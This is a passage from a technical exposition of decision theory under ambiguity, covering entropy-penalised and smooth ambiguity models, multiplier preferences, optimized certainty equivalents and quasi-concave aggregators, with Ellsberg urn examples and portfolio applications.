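The last term is zero at ν = ν* and positive everywhere else, so the minimum is −(1/γ) log Z, and only the tilted weights attain it.

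For the urn with two compositions, equal reference weights and γ = 6, the bet on black has the profile (1/6, 1/2), which gives the exponentials e^(−1) = 0.368 and e^(−3) = 0.050. Their average is 0.209, so the value of the bet is −(1/6) log 0.209 = 0.261. In the worst case, the weight on the composition with few black balls rises from 0.5 to 0.881, which gives black a probability of 0.206. The relative entropy is 0.328, so the penalty is 0.328/6 = 0.055. The sum 0.206 + 0.055 is again 0.261.

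Red and black-or-yellow have flat profiles, so they keep their values of 1/3 and 2/3, while red-or-yellow is worth 0.594. The chooser therefore shows Ellsberg's pattern. At these stakes her values are close to those of the chooser with a tolerance of 0.1. But if winning is worth only 0.3, she still prefers red (0.100) to black (0.093), whereas the chooser with the tolerance is indifferent.

| γ | Value of the bet on black | Weight on the composition with few black balls | Implied chance of black | Penalty |
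|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.583 | 0.306 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.261 | 0.881 | 0.206 | 0.055 |
| 30 | 0.190 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.023 |
| Limit at infinity | 0.167 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |

For small γ, expanding the logarithm gives approximately

ḡ − (γ/2) Var_μ(g),

the average minus a multiple of the variance across priors. The average is the limit as γ goes to zero. For large γ, let θ′ be the prior with the lowest entry among those with positive reference weight. The integral of exp(−γg) lies between μ(θ′) exp(−γg(θ′)) and exp(−γg(θ′)), so the value lies between g(θ′) and g(θ′) + (1/γ) log(1/μ(θ′)). As γ goes to infinity, it falls to the minimum over the priors that the reference weights do not exclude. Like the tolerance, γ depends on the unit of utility: if u doubles, γ must halve.

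The tilted weights are positive wherever the reference weights are, so raising any entry with positive reference weight raises the value. The monotone mean-variance rule assigns (0, 10) and (0, 1000) the same value, whereas the exponential rule with γ = 6 assigns (0, 1000) a higher value, though only by about 10^(−27).

Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes Under Ambiguity*, apply the exponential rule to multi-period decisions in which an unknown parameter governs how the system moves. Under continuity and compactness conditions, they prove that an optimal policy exists and that it is also optimal for an ordinary Bayesian with more pessimistic weights on the parameter. These minimising weights depend on the problem, so they can change when the set of available actions changes.

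### The smooth ambiguity model

The exponential average also arises in a model that starts from attitudes to uncertainty instead of a penalty. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, value an act at

∫φ(m_X(θ)) dμ(θ),

where φ is an increasing function. The chooser first computes the expected utility under each prior, then transforms these numbers by φ and averages them with the weights μ. If φ is linear, she maximises expected utility under the mixture P_μ. If φ is concave, she dislikes spread in the expected utilities, just as a person with a concave utility function for money dislikes spread in payoffs.

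Three axioms lead to this formula. The chooser ranks lotteries with known odds by expected utility, which gives u. She also ranks bets on which prior is right by expected utility, with weights μ and a possibly different utility function v. Finally, she is indifferent between an act and a bet that pays the act's certainty equivalent under P_θ if P_θ is the right prior. The function φ is v composed with the inverse of u, so aversion to ambiguity means being more averse to risk in bets on priors than in lotteries.

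One objection is that nobody can settle a bet on which prior is right. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that verifiable events can take the place of priors, such as a particular expert being the best informed. John, for example, could bet on which of his five heart-disease calculators is the most accurate. Denti and Pomatto (2022) avoid such bets by deriving the model from preferences over Anscombe-Aumann acts alone.

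Suppose that avoiding heart disease has utility 1 for John and developing it has utility 0. The five calculators give him expected utilities of 0.75, 0.73, 0.75, 0.47 and 0.50, with an average of 0.64. If he weights them equally and uses φ(x) = −exp(−6x), the value is 0.59, the same as if his risk were known to be 41 per cent rather than the average of 36. The tilted weights put 76 per cent on the two most pessimistic calculators, up from 40 per cent.

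Klibanoff and colleagues wanted to separate what a person believes from how much she dislikes ambiguity, since the maxmin set of priors mixes the two. In their model, φ can change while μ stays fixed. If two people have the same u and μ, the one whose φ is a concave transformation of the other's is more ambiguity averse. Their natural measure of this aversion is −φ″/φ′, which is the constant γ when φ is exponential. As this measure grows without limit at every level of utility, choices approach the maxmin rule over the priors that μ gives weight to.

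### Why translation invariance requires an exponential

To compare the smooth model with the dual formula, express the value of a profile g in units of utility, as a certainty equivalent:

C(g) = φ⁻¹( ∫φ(g) dμ ).

If φ(x) = −exp(−γx), C(g) is the left side of the Donsker–Varadhan identity. Adding k to every entry of g then multiplies the integral by exp(−γk), so C(g) rises by k. C(g) also rises by k if φ is linear, because C is then an average, but this holds for no other φ.

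For the proof, suppose that utilities can take any real value, that φ is continuous and strictly increasing, and that some set A of priors has a weight p strictly between 0 and 1. Fix k and let φ_k(x) = φ(x + k). The equation C(g + k) = C(g) + k means that φ and φ_k give every profile the same certainty equivalent. Let h be the function that turns φ(x) into φ_k(x). Applied to a profile with entry x on A and y elsewhere, this gives

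h( pφ(x) + (1−p)φ(y) ) = p h(φ(x)) + (1−p) h(φ(y)).

A continuous function with this property is a straight line. Subtracting from h the line through two points on its graph leaves a difference that has the same property and is zero at both points. If the difference had a positive maximum between them, the leftmost point attaining it would be a mixture, with weight p, of a point slightly to its left and one slightly to its right. The difference is strictly below the maximum at the left point and no higher than the maximum at the right point, so the mixture of the two values is below the maximum, which contradicts the property. The same argument excludes a negative minimum.

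Therefore φ(x + k) = a(k)φ(x) + b(k) for some numbers a(k) > 0 and b(k). Adding a constant to φ changes no choice, so we can set φ(0) = 0, which gives b(k) = φ(k). Exchanging x and k leaves the left side unchanged, so

a(k)φ(x) + φ(k) = a(x)φ(k) + φ(x).

So (a(k) − 1)/φ(k) is the same number c for every k other than 0. If c = 0, then φ(x + k) = φ(x) + φ(k), and since φ is increasing, it is linear. If c is not 0, then a(k) = 1 + cφ(k), and substitution gives a(x + k) = a(x)a(k). A continuous positive function with this property is an exponential, a(x) = exp(−γx), so φ is also an exponential, up to scale and an added constant. Concavity requires γ > 0.

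Klibanoff and colleagues state the result in terms of choices between acts. In their version, which also covers bounded ranges of utility, φ is linear or exponential if and only if adding the same utility to two acts in every state never reverses their order. A smooth model with a logarithmic or power φ is therefore outside the class of variational preferences, even though φ is concave.

### Multiplier preferences

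So far the penalty applies to weights over priors, and the priors themselves are fixed. In Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, the chooser has one reference prior P, and the penalty applies to departures from it:

V(X) = min_Q { E_Q[u(X)] + (1/δ) D(Q‖P) } = −(1/δ) log E_P[exp(−δu(X))].

The identity is the same, with states in place of priors, but the preferences can be very different. If P gives each colour in the urn a chance of 1/3 and δ = 6, a bet on any one colour is worth 0.067 and a bet on any two 0.182. The chooser is therefore indifferent within each of Ellsberg's pairs. She also values the bet on red far below a lottery with a known 1/3 chance of winning, as though she did not believe that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

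A penalty on weights permits only mixtures of the two compositions, all of which give red a chance of 1/3, whereas a penalty on the prior permits every distribution over colours. The penalty on the prior is also lower where both penalties are finite. With a coefficient of 1/6, for example, the composition with few black balls has a penalty of 0.116 when the penalty is on weights and 0.015 when it is on the prior.

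Strzalecki's axioms explain the indifference. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini had doubted that any meaningful axiom would single out relative entropy among the penalties their theorem allows. They compared it to the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use because it is convenient. Strzalecki showed that it is enough to add three of Savage's axioms to those for variational preferences:

- The sure-thing principle.
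- A bettor's choice between two events does not depend on the size of the prizes.
- A continuity condition, under which the states can be divided into events so unlikely that changing an act on one of them does not reverse a strict preference.

With these axioms, the chooser ranks acts by the expectation of φ(u(X)) under a single prior. Weak certainty independence then makes φ linear or exponential, and uncertainty aversion makes it concave. Ellsberg's choices in the three-colour urn violate the sure-thing principle, so no multiplier preference over bets on those colours can produce them.

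Multiplier preferences can still explain Ellsberg's other experiment, which has two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Strzalecki treats a bet on the known urn as a lottery and a bet on the unknown urn as an act. Suppose a winning bet pays 1. For a person with u(x) = x and δ = 1, a bet on the known urn is worth 0.50 and a bet on the unknown urn 0.38. A second person, who maximizes expected utility with u(x) = −exp(−x), finds either bet as good as a sure 0.38. The two people would make identical choices if offered only bets on the unknown urn, so an experimenter needs the bets on the known urn to distinguish mistrust of the prior from risk aversion. The gap between 0.50 and 0.38 then identifies δ.

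When these models are applied over time, it matters whether the penalty applies to the weights on the priors or to the mixture of the priors. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, compare the two penalties over a short interval of length ε. Random shocks give log returns a variance proportional to ε. Two priors that disagree about average growth give expected log returns that differ by an amount proportional to ε, so the variance across priors is proportional to ε². For small ε, each penalty reduces value by roughly its coefficient times half the relevant variance. The penalty on weights therefore has no effect in continuous time unless its coefficient γ grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the penalty on the mixture needs no rescaling. Hansen and Miao recommend rescaling γ and see little reason to keep it fixed as the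 interval changes.

### Two entropy penalties at once

A chooser may distrust both her weights and each of her priors. In a 2007 paper on learning about a hidden state, Hansen and Sargent used one entropy penalty for each kind of doubt. In the present notation, such a chooser first values the act under each prior with a penalty for departures from that prior, and then combines the results with a penalty for departures from the reference weights:

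v_θ(X) = −(1/δ) log E_θ[exp(−δu(X))],

V(X) = −(1/γ) log ∫exp(−γv_θ(X)) dμ(θ).

Here δ measures caution about each prior and γ measures caution about the weights. If the two are equal, exp(−γv_θ(X)) is simply E_θ[exp(−δu(X))]. Averaging over priors turns this into an expectation under the mixture, so

V(X) = −(1/δ) log E_{P_μ}[exp(−δu(X))],

a multiplier preference with reference prior P_μ. Hansen and Sargent knew of this simplification. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves the converse: the two penalties amount to a single relative-entropy penalty only if their coefficients agree.

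The proof considers the joint distribution of the prior and the state. An adversary picks weights ν and, for each θ, a distribution Q_θ over states. Relative entropy obeys a chain rule, under which the entropy of this joint distribution to the reference one is

D(ν‖μ) + ∫D(Q_θ‖P_θ) dν(θ).

A single entropy penalty gives the same coefficient to the term for the weights on priors and the term for the distributions over states, whereas the two-part criterion gives them coefficients 1/γ and 1/δ. If a single penalty equals the two-part penalty for every joint distribution, both are zero at the same joint distribution, so they have the same reference distribution. Changing only the weights then shows that the single coefficient is 1/γ, and changing only the distributions over states shows that it is 1/δ, so γ must equal δ. This argument requires μ to give positive weight to more than one prior,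 since otherwise the weights cannot vary.

The urn shows what depends on the difference between the coefficients.

| δ (each prior) | γ (weights) | Red | Black | Red-or-yellow | Black-or-yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at 0 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.261 | 0.594 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.237 | 0.197 | 0.478 | 0.547 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.202 | 0.182 |

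A bet on red has the same value under both compositions, so γ does not affect it. A bet on black has different values under the two, and its overall value falls as γ rises. The two bets are equally good when γ = δ, so Ellsberg's pattern appears only if the chooser is more cautious about her weights than about each prior. If she is less cautious about the weights, both of the preferences Ellsberg described reverse. Setting γ = δ to simplify a model therefore removes the behaviour that motivated the theory.

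It might still be possible to represent unequal coefficients by one penalty with a different coefficient and reference prior. Hashidate shows that this fails whenever there are exactly two priors and at least three states, as in the urn. Let r be the share of an act's variance under P_μ that comes from disagreement between the priors about its expected utility. For small stakes, the chooser acts as if she had a single caution parameter equal to

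(1 − r)δ + rγ.

For the bet on red, r is 0. For the bet on black, the variance across priors is 1/36 and the total variance is 2/9, so r is 1/8. With δ = 1 and γ = 6, the apparent caution is 1 for red and 1.625 for black. At the stakes in the table, the exact figure for black is 1.55. No single parameter fits both bets. Because apparent caution varies with r, an observer can estimate δ and γ separately from choices among acts with different values of r. Hashidate suggests that a short-dated claim on which forecasts agree mostly reveals δ, and that insurance against rare disasters reveals more about γ.

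For a given δ, the exponential is the only continuous, increasing φ for which combining the values v_θ always gives a single penalty. Among the power divergences, a family that includes the chi-square penalty, only relative entropy allows this.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

The smooth model loses translation invariance for almost every φ, but a small change to the formula restores it. Let φ be concave and non-decreasing, with φ(0) = 0 and φ(x) ≤ x for every x. The optimized certainty equivalent of a profile is

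Φ(g) = sup_η { η + ∫φ(g − η) dμ }.

The chooser takes a sure amount η from the profile, counts it in full, and values what remains with φ. She picks the η that makes the total highest. If every entry rises by k, she can raise η by k, so the value also rises by k. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, trace the idea to their 1986 work and show that the value, with its sign reversed, is a convex risk measure.

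The penalty follows from the conjugation formula. Substitute h = g − η in Φ(g) − ∫g dν. The amount η cancels because the weights ν sum to 1, which leaves

α(ν) = sup_h { ∫φ(h) dμ − ∫h dν } = ∫ψ(dν/dμ) dμ, with ψ(y) = sup_x { φ(x) − xy }.

When the scenario set is finite, the density dν/dμ is the ratio ν(θ)/μ(θ) of new to reference weights. A penalty that averages a convex function of this density is called a divergence.

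For φ(x) = (1 − exp(−γx))/γ, the penalty is relative entropy divided by γ. The best η is then the value of the profile, and Φ equals the exponential average. If φ is neither linear nor exponential, the smooth model's certainty equivalent differs from the optimized one, because only the optimized one is translation-invariant. Setting φ(x) = x − x²/2 for x ≤ 1 and φ(x) = 1/2 for x > 1 gives the monotone mean-variance rule.

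Another case is φ(x) = min{0, x}/t for some t between 0 and 1. Here ψ(y) is 0 if y is between 0 and 1/t and infinite otherwise. This is the penalty of Average Value at Risk, which *Convex and coherent risk measures* (Föllmer and Schied, 2008) treats as a case of the same formula. The rule averages a profile's entries over the worst share t of the priors. In the urn with t = 2/3, neither prior's weight can exceed 3/4, so the rule equals Ellsberg's blend of half the average and half the minimum.

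*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) gave the first axioms specific to these rules. The paper deals with losses whose distribution is known, and the conditions below restate its axioms for profiles. Normalization requires a constant profile k to be worth k. Strong risk aversion requires that spreading out a profile's distribution without changing its mean never raises its value. The new axiom, fair-coin compensation, concerns two people with the same aggregator who toss a coin to decide who gets profile g and who gets profile h. Before the toss, they may agree that whoever gets g will pay the other an amount a. The axiom requires the best such agreement to be worth, to each of them before the toss, the average of the values of g and h. For example, if g is a sure 1 and h a sure 0, a payment of 1/2 leaves both with a sure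 1/2.

Every optimized certainty equivalent satisfies this axiom. With a payment of a, each person's prospect is worth

sup_η { η + ½∫φ(g − a − η) dμ + ½∫φ(h + a − η) dμ }.

Let η₁ = η + a and η₂ = η − a, so that η is their average. If a can also vary, η₁ and η₂ can take any values independently. The expression then splits into half the value of g plus half the value of h.

Blier-Wong and colleagues prove the harder converse, that no other rule satisfies all three axioms when no single outcome of the underlying randomness has positive probability. Their theorem allows the ordinary mean-variance rule, but monotonicity excludes it. The average of two such rules may fail the compensation axiom because each may need a different payment, as happens when we average the results for the worst 10 per cent and the worst 50 per cent of priors. If we require positive homogeneity as well as monotonicity,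 only mixtures of the plain average and the average of a worst share remain. If we instead require that two profiles keep their order when each is mixed with the same third profile by a coin toss, only the exponential rule and its limit, the plain average, remain. These axioms all compare known distributions, so they support a divergence penalty on weights only for a chooser who treats the reference weights μ as known odds.

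### A penalty or a hard limit

Instead of a penalty, a modeller can set a limit on relative entropy and take the plain worst case within it:

Φ_ρ(g) = min { ∫g dν : D(ν‖μ) ≤ ρ }.

The permitted weights form a ball of radius ρ around the reference weights. This is a maxmin rule, as Strzalecki notes of the version for a single reference prior. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) contrasts the sharp penalty that such a set implies with smoother penalties based on distance from a reference distribution.

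If ρ = 0.328, which is the relative entropy of the worst-case weights for the bet on black under the penalty with γ = 6, then the weight on the urn composition with few black balls can range from 0.119 to 0.881.

| Utility of winning a bet on black | Value with the penalty | Weight on few black balls | Value with the ball | Weight on few black balls | γ that gives the ball's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
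| 0.3 | 0.093 | 0.646 | 0.062 | 0.881 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.881 | 0.206 | 0.881 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.782 | 1.000 | 2.064 | 0.881 | 0.6 |

The ball gives a lower value than the penalty when stakes are small and a higher value when they are large. This is because the minimising weights stay at the edge of the ball whatever the stakes, but under the penalty they move further from the reference as more utility is at risk.

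Lagrangian duality connects the two rules. Writing Φ_γ for the exponential aggregator, we have for ρ > 0

Φ_ρ(g) = sup_{γ>0} { Φ_γ(g) − ρ/γ }.

For the bet on black with a winning utility of 1, the supremum is 0.261 − 0.055 = 0.206, reached at γ = 6. The best γ depends on the act, as the last column of the table shows, so the two rules can share a worst case in one problem and still rank other acts differently. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates versions of robust control over time to one another and to the maxmin rule.

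One practical advantage of a radius over γ is that a modeller can keep the same radius after rescaling u, because relative entropy does not depend on the unit of utility. Economists have nevertheless mostly used the penalty, which Strzalecki attributes to its greater tractability. The difference can be small when there are finitely many states. In *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, Melo (2026) studies a person who pays for information before choosing and who considers every distribution over states within a divergence ball. For a broad class of divergences, the worst-case problem reduces to a concave maximisation with finitely many variables.

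## When adding a constant changes the attitude to ambiguity

The representation that adds a penalty to expected utility requires translation invariance. The geometric mean of a profile, which is the certainty equivalent in the smooth ambiguity model when φ is the logarithm, lacks this property. With equal weights, it values the profile (1, 4) at 2, but adding 5 to both entries raises the value to √54 ≈ 7.35, not to 7. A chooser who uses it becomes less averse to ambiguity as she becomes better off, as many experimental subjects do.

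### A penalty that multiplies

With reference weights μ, the geometric mean of a profile with positive entries is

Φ(g) = exp ∫log g dμ.

Let Q be any other distribution over the entries, which can belong to priors or to states. We can write E_Q[g] as the average of g·Q/μ under μ. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

log E_Q[g] ≥ ∫log(g·Q/μ) dμ = log Φ(g) − D(μ‖Q).

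The two sides are equal when g·Q/μ is the same for every entry, which means that Q(θ) is proportional to μ(θ)/g(θ). Taking exponentials gives the dual formula

Φ(g) = min_Q { E_Q[g] × exp(D(μ‖Q)) }.

For (1, 4), the minimising weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/4, so Q = (0.8, 0.2). The expectation is 1.6, the factor is 1/(2√(0.8 × 0.2)) = 1.25, and their product is 2.

| Profile | Minimising Q | E_Q[g] | Factor | Value | Amount below the average |
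|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (0.800, 0.200) | 1.60 | 1.250 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| (6, 9) | (0.600, 0.400) | 7.20 | 1.021 | 7.35 | 0.15 |
| (101, 104) | (0.507, 0.493) | 102.48 | 1.000 | 102.49 | 0.01 |

The entries differ by 3 in every row, but the minimising weights approach the reference weights as the entries rise. The relative entropy takes its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the exponential rule. A Q that puts zero weight on an entry with positive reference weight therefore has an infinite factor here but a finite penalty under the exponential rule.

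The penalty is multiplicative because the geometric mean is positively homogeneous. Chateauneuf and Faro's confidence preferences (2009) have this form in general. Their representation divides expected utility under Q by a number that measures the chooser's confidence in Q. Here that number is exp(−D(μ‖Q)), which is 0.8 for the Q that determines the value of (1, 4).

### The general formula for quasi-concave aggregators

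Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty averse preferences*, cover additive and multiplicative penalties in one theorem. They keep monotonicity and uncertainty aversion but require independence only for constant acts, so a sure gain can change the attitude to ambiguity in any way. The value of an act is then

V(X) = min_Q G(E_Q[u(X)], Q),

where the function G depends on both the expected utility and the distribution. In terms of the aggregator,

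G(t, Q) = sup { Φ(h) : E_Q[h] ≤ t }.

In consumer theory terms, if Q is a list of prices and t is a budget, G(t, Q) is the highest utility the budget can buy. The geometric mean is a Cobb–Douglas utility function with equal weights, so the consumer spends half the budget on each entry. This gives h = (t/(2q₁), t/(2q₂)), whose utility is t/(2√(q₁q₂)), or t × exp(D(μ‖Q)).

The proof is short when profiles have finitely many entries and Φ is continuous. For any Q, G(E_Q[g], Q) is at least Φ(g), because g is one of the profiles in the supremum. To find a Q that gives equality, consider the set of profiles worth more than g. (If there are none, any Q will do.) This set is convex because Φ is quasi-concave and open because Φ is continuous, so some hyperplane through g has the whole set strictly on one side. Raising an entry never takes a profile out of the set, so the hyperplane's coefficients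 can be chosen to be non-negative and rescaled to sum to 1. Under the resulting Q, every profile worth more than g has a higher expectation than g. Hence no profile with an expectation of at most E_Q[g] is worth more than g, so G(E_Q[g], Q) = Φ(g).

The proof for concave aggregators used a plane tangent to the graph of Φ. This argument instead separates g from a set of better profiles, so it also covers the product g₁g₂, which is quasi-concave but not concave. For the product, G is the square of its value for the geometric mean.

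Cerreia-Vioglio (2011), in *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, lists the conditions on G when utilities can take any real value:

- G(t, Q) is increasing in t.
- G is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in t and Q together, so its value at a mixture of two pairs never exceeds the higher of its values at the two.
- The minimum of G(t, Q) over Q is t, which makes a constant profile t worth t.
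- The aggregator that G defines is continuous.

Preferences determine u up to its zero and unit, and for a given u they determine G uniquely.

The additive penalty follows if we restore translation invariance. Write h = f + t in the supremum, so that E_Q[f] ≤ 0 and Φ(h) = Φ(f) + t. Then

G(t, Q) = t + sup { Φ(f) : E_Q[f] ≤ 0 } = t + c(Q).

The supremum no longer depends on t, and it equals the minimal penalty.

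Kupper and Drapeau (2010), in *Risk Preferences and their Robust Representation*, slides for a paper that appeared in 2013, reach the same kind of formula for financial risk. For a convex risk measure, which is cash-invariant, adding cash moves a position into a single acceptance set. The acceptance sets for other levels of risk are shifted copies of this set, so one penalty is enough. Without cash-invariance, each level of risk m has its own acceptance set and its own penalty α(Q, m), the largest expected loss under Q among positions with risk of at most m. A position has risk of at most m exactly when its expected loss under Q is at most α(Q, m) for every Q. The dual formula gives the position's risk as the lowest m that meets this condition. *Portfolio optimization with two quasiconvex risk measures* (2020) applies their result to an investor whose problem involves two such measures.

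If the chooser starts from a set of priors, a weaker form of caution limits how much G can vary within it. Cerreia-Vioglio relaxes the axiom of caution, under which a person takes a sure outcome unless an act is better under every prior. The weaker axiom requires only that, for each sure outcome x, some sure outcome y is at least as good as every act that is no better than x under at least one prior. The urn chooser with a tolerance of 0.1 satisfies it, because an act whose lowest expected utility is below k is never worth more than k + 0.1 to her. The geometric mean violates it, since the profile (1, T) is worth √T, which has no upper limit. Given the other axioms, the weaker axiom holds exactly when, for each t, G(t, Q) is bounded over the set of priors.

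### Penalties that grow as the act improves

Decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion means that if an act is at least as good as a sure outcome, it remains so after the same rise in utility in every state. Xue shows that uncertainty-averse preferences with this property have the form

V(X) = min_Q { E_Q[u(X)] + c(E_Q[u(X)], Q) },

where the penalty c(t, Q) never falls as t rises. For the geometric mean, c(t, Q) = t(exp(D(μ‖Q)) − 1). The distribution (0.8, 0.2) has a penalty of 0.4 for the profile (1, 4) and 1.65 for (6, 9). Under the higher penalty, the total for (6, 9) is 8.25, so this distribution no longer determines the value.

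Xue gives an example with an urn of 100 balls, of which 33 are red and 67 are black or yellow. A bet on a colour pays t + 100 dollars if that colour comes up and t dollars otherwise. If a risk-neutral chooser satisfies weak certainty independence, her ranking of red and black is the same for every t. If her aversion to ambiguity decreases as t rises, she can prefer red when t is low and black when it is high. Suppose she values a bet at the equally weighted geometric mean of its expected payoffs under two compositions, with 17 and 50 black balls. Red is worth 33 + t, and black is worth √((17 + t)(50 + t)). The two are equal at t = 239. Above that amount she prefers black, because its slightly higher average payoff of 33.5 + t outweighs her remaining aversion to ambiguity.

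The same preferences also have a representation without a penalty. The chooser has a set of best-guess priors and takes the worst case over all priors within some distance of that set. The distance shrinks as the utility she is sure of rises. For the geometric mean, the best-guess set contains only μ, which explains why the value approaches the plain average.

Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, drop uncertainty aversion and let the available penalties depend on the act:

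V(X) = max_{c∈C_X} min_Q { E_Q[u(X)] + c(Q) }.

As in other models with two selves, an optimistic self takes the maximum. Ambiguity aversion is decreasing if a better act gives this self a larger set C_X of penalties to choose from.

The geometric mean needs just one penalty for each level of value v:

c_v(Q) = v(1 − exp(−D(μ‖Q))).

If g is worth v, the multiplicative formula gives E_Q[g] ≥ v × exp(−D(μ‖Q)), with equality at the minimising Q. Adding c_v(Q) to both sides makes the right side v, so the minimum of E_Q[g] + c_v(Q) is v. For (1, 4), the minimum is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2. Let C_X contain the penalties for all levels up to the value of X. They rise with the level, so the optimistic self picks the highest one. Because the penalty depends on the value of the act, a modeller who knows only the collection of penalties c_v must find v and the minimum together.

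Quasi-concavity, unlike concavity, also allows decreasing relative aversion, under which scaling an act down lowers its value more than proportionally. In the smooth model with equal weights, let φ(x) = x + √x. For (0, 4), the average of φ is 3 and the certainty equivalent is 1.70. Scaling by a quarter gives (0, 1), for which the average is 1 and the certainty equivalent is 0.38, less than a quarter of 1.70. Both absolute and relative aversion decrease under this φ. Because φ is concave, the aggregator is quasi-concave, so this chooser still values hedges.

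If people do not value all hedges, decreasing relative aversion can lead them to bet against each other even when their total wealth is certain. Fabbri and colleagues give an example. Risk-averse expected-utility maximisers with the same beliefs have no reason to make such bets. Under some regularity conditions, decreasing absolute aversion combined with increasing relative aversion makes such bets inefficient.

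### Measures whose total mass is not one

If Φ is concave as well as monotone, an additive formula is still available, but the distributions in it need not be probabilities. The tangent plane at a profile has non-negative slopes m(θ), and without translation invariance their sum can differ from 1. The rest of the proof for finitely many priors needs no change. It gives

Φ(g) = min_m { ∫g dm + b(m) }, with b(m) = sup_h { Φ(h) − ∫h dm },

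where m runs over all non-negative measures on the scenario set. We can write m = λQ, with total mass λ and a probability distribution Q whenever λ is positive.

The slopes of the geometric mean at (1, 4) are 1 and 1/4, so the total mass is λ = 1.25 and Q = (0.8, 0.2). The constant b(m) is 0 because the geometric mean is positively homogeneous, so the total mass equals the factor in the multiplicative formula. The total mass also measures how strongly the value responds to a sure gain. Adding a small amount ε to both entries raises the value by about 1.25ε at (1, 4) and about 1.02ε at (6, 9).

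In finance, the mass can instead be below 1. A risk measure is cash-subadditive if an extra pound lowers the required capital by at most a pound. In aggregator notation, this means Φ(g − k) ≥ Φ(g) − k for every k > 0. The tangent plane gives Φ(g − k) ≤ Φ(g) − kλ, so the mass λ is at most 1. This suits a regulator who sets capital today against later losses without knowing the interest rate, since λ then acts as a discount factor. *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (2026) derives a dual formula for the worst case over uncertain positions when the original measure is quasi-convex and cash-subadditive.

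### Infradistributions

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment, uses the same measures and constants. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines an a-measure as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution and λ and b are non-negative. The pair gives a function f the value λE_μ[f] + b. An infradistribution is a set of such pairs, and the agent values f at the infimum over the set. The general theory also requires the constant functions 0 and 1 to have values 0 and 1, and imposes convexity and continuity conditions. For each measure m, only the lowest constant paired with it matters, and this constant is b(m).

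| Condition on the lowest pairs | Name | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 and b = 0 | Crisp | Maxmin |
| λ = 1 | C-additive | Variational |
| b = 0 | Homogeneous | Positively homogeneous |

The geometric mean is homogeneous, but its slopes grow without limit near 0, so versions of the theory that require Lipschitz continuity exclude it.

The constant b helps keep plans consistent. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent moves their value into b instead of discarding it. In the urn with every composition allowed, suppose the chooser wins if the ball is yellow and otherwise bets on red or black. After the announcement "not yellow", a prior with chance q of black becomes a measure with mass 1/3 on red and q on black, plus a constant of 2/3 − q. Red is worth the minimum of 1 − q, which is 1/3, and black is worth 2/3. These are the values of the two plans before the announcement,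 so the preference does not reverse. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection to other consistent rules still applies, because the choice depends on what a yellow ball would have paid.

### Exchanging the maximum and the minimum

With any of these dual formulas, the chooser looks for the act with the highest minimum over Q. Finding the best act for each Q first and then minimising over Q is often easier, but the resulting value can be higher than the highest minimum, and is never lower.

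Suppose someone choosing a bet on the urn with two possible compositions uses the plain minimum and must bet on either black or yellow. Each bet has a minimum of 1/6, so taking the minimum first and then choosing the best bet gives 1/6. If w is the weight on the composition with few black balls, the better bet under w is worth at least 1/3, with equality at w = 1/2, so choosing the best bet for each w and then taking the minimum gives 1/3. If she can also toss a coin to choose the colour, the even mixture is worth 1/3 under both compositions, and both orders give 1/3.

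Sion's 1958 minimax theorem gives general conditions for the exchange. The available acts and the distributions must each form a convex set, and one of these sets must be compact. The objective must be quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in the act, and quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in the distribution. The conditions on G make the objective quasi-convex in Q, and it is quasi-concave in the act if the available acts are closed under mixing.

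Even when the exchange is valid, the minimising distribution may not determine the choice. At w = 1/2, the bets on black and yellow and all their mixtures have an expected utility of 1/3, but only the even mixture guarantees it. A modeller who solves the problem for the minimising Q therefore needs either a unique solution or a check of which solution attains the value.

### A fund manager who does not know the expected return

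In *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the exchange to study a fund manager who trades a stock and a bond for ten years. The bond returns 2 per cent a year. The stock's expected return is either 3 or 9 per cent, and the manager initially gives the higher figure a probability of 0.8. She starts with wealth of 10 and learns from prices as she trades. Her fee is 0.02 plus a fifth of any final wealth above 1, and her utility is twice the square root of the fee. Utility is flat in wealth up to 1 and rises above it, so it is not concave in wealth.

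For power, logarithmic and exponential φ, the function G(t, Q) is linear in t, up to an added constant, on the relevant range. So for a given Q, the best strategy maximises ordinary expected utility with Q as the prior over returns. Borgonovo and colleagues solve this problem by updating Q from prices and replacing the utility of wealth with its concave envelope, the smallest concave function nowhere below it. They then minimise over Q. The manager therefore trades like someone who is neutral to ambiguity but has a more pessimistic prior.

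Their proof that the exchange is valid has a gap. They infer that utility is quasi-concave in the strategy because it increases with wealth and wealth is linear in the strategy, but this is not sufficient. For example, if two states are equally likely and the fee is all wealth above 1, final wealth of (2, 0) or (0, 2) gives an expected fee of 0.5, but the even mixture (1, 1) gives no fee.

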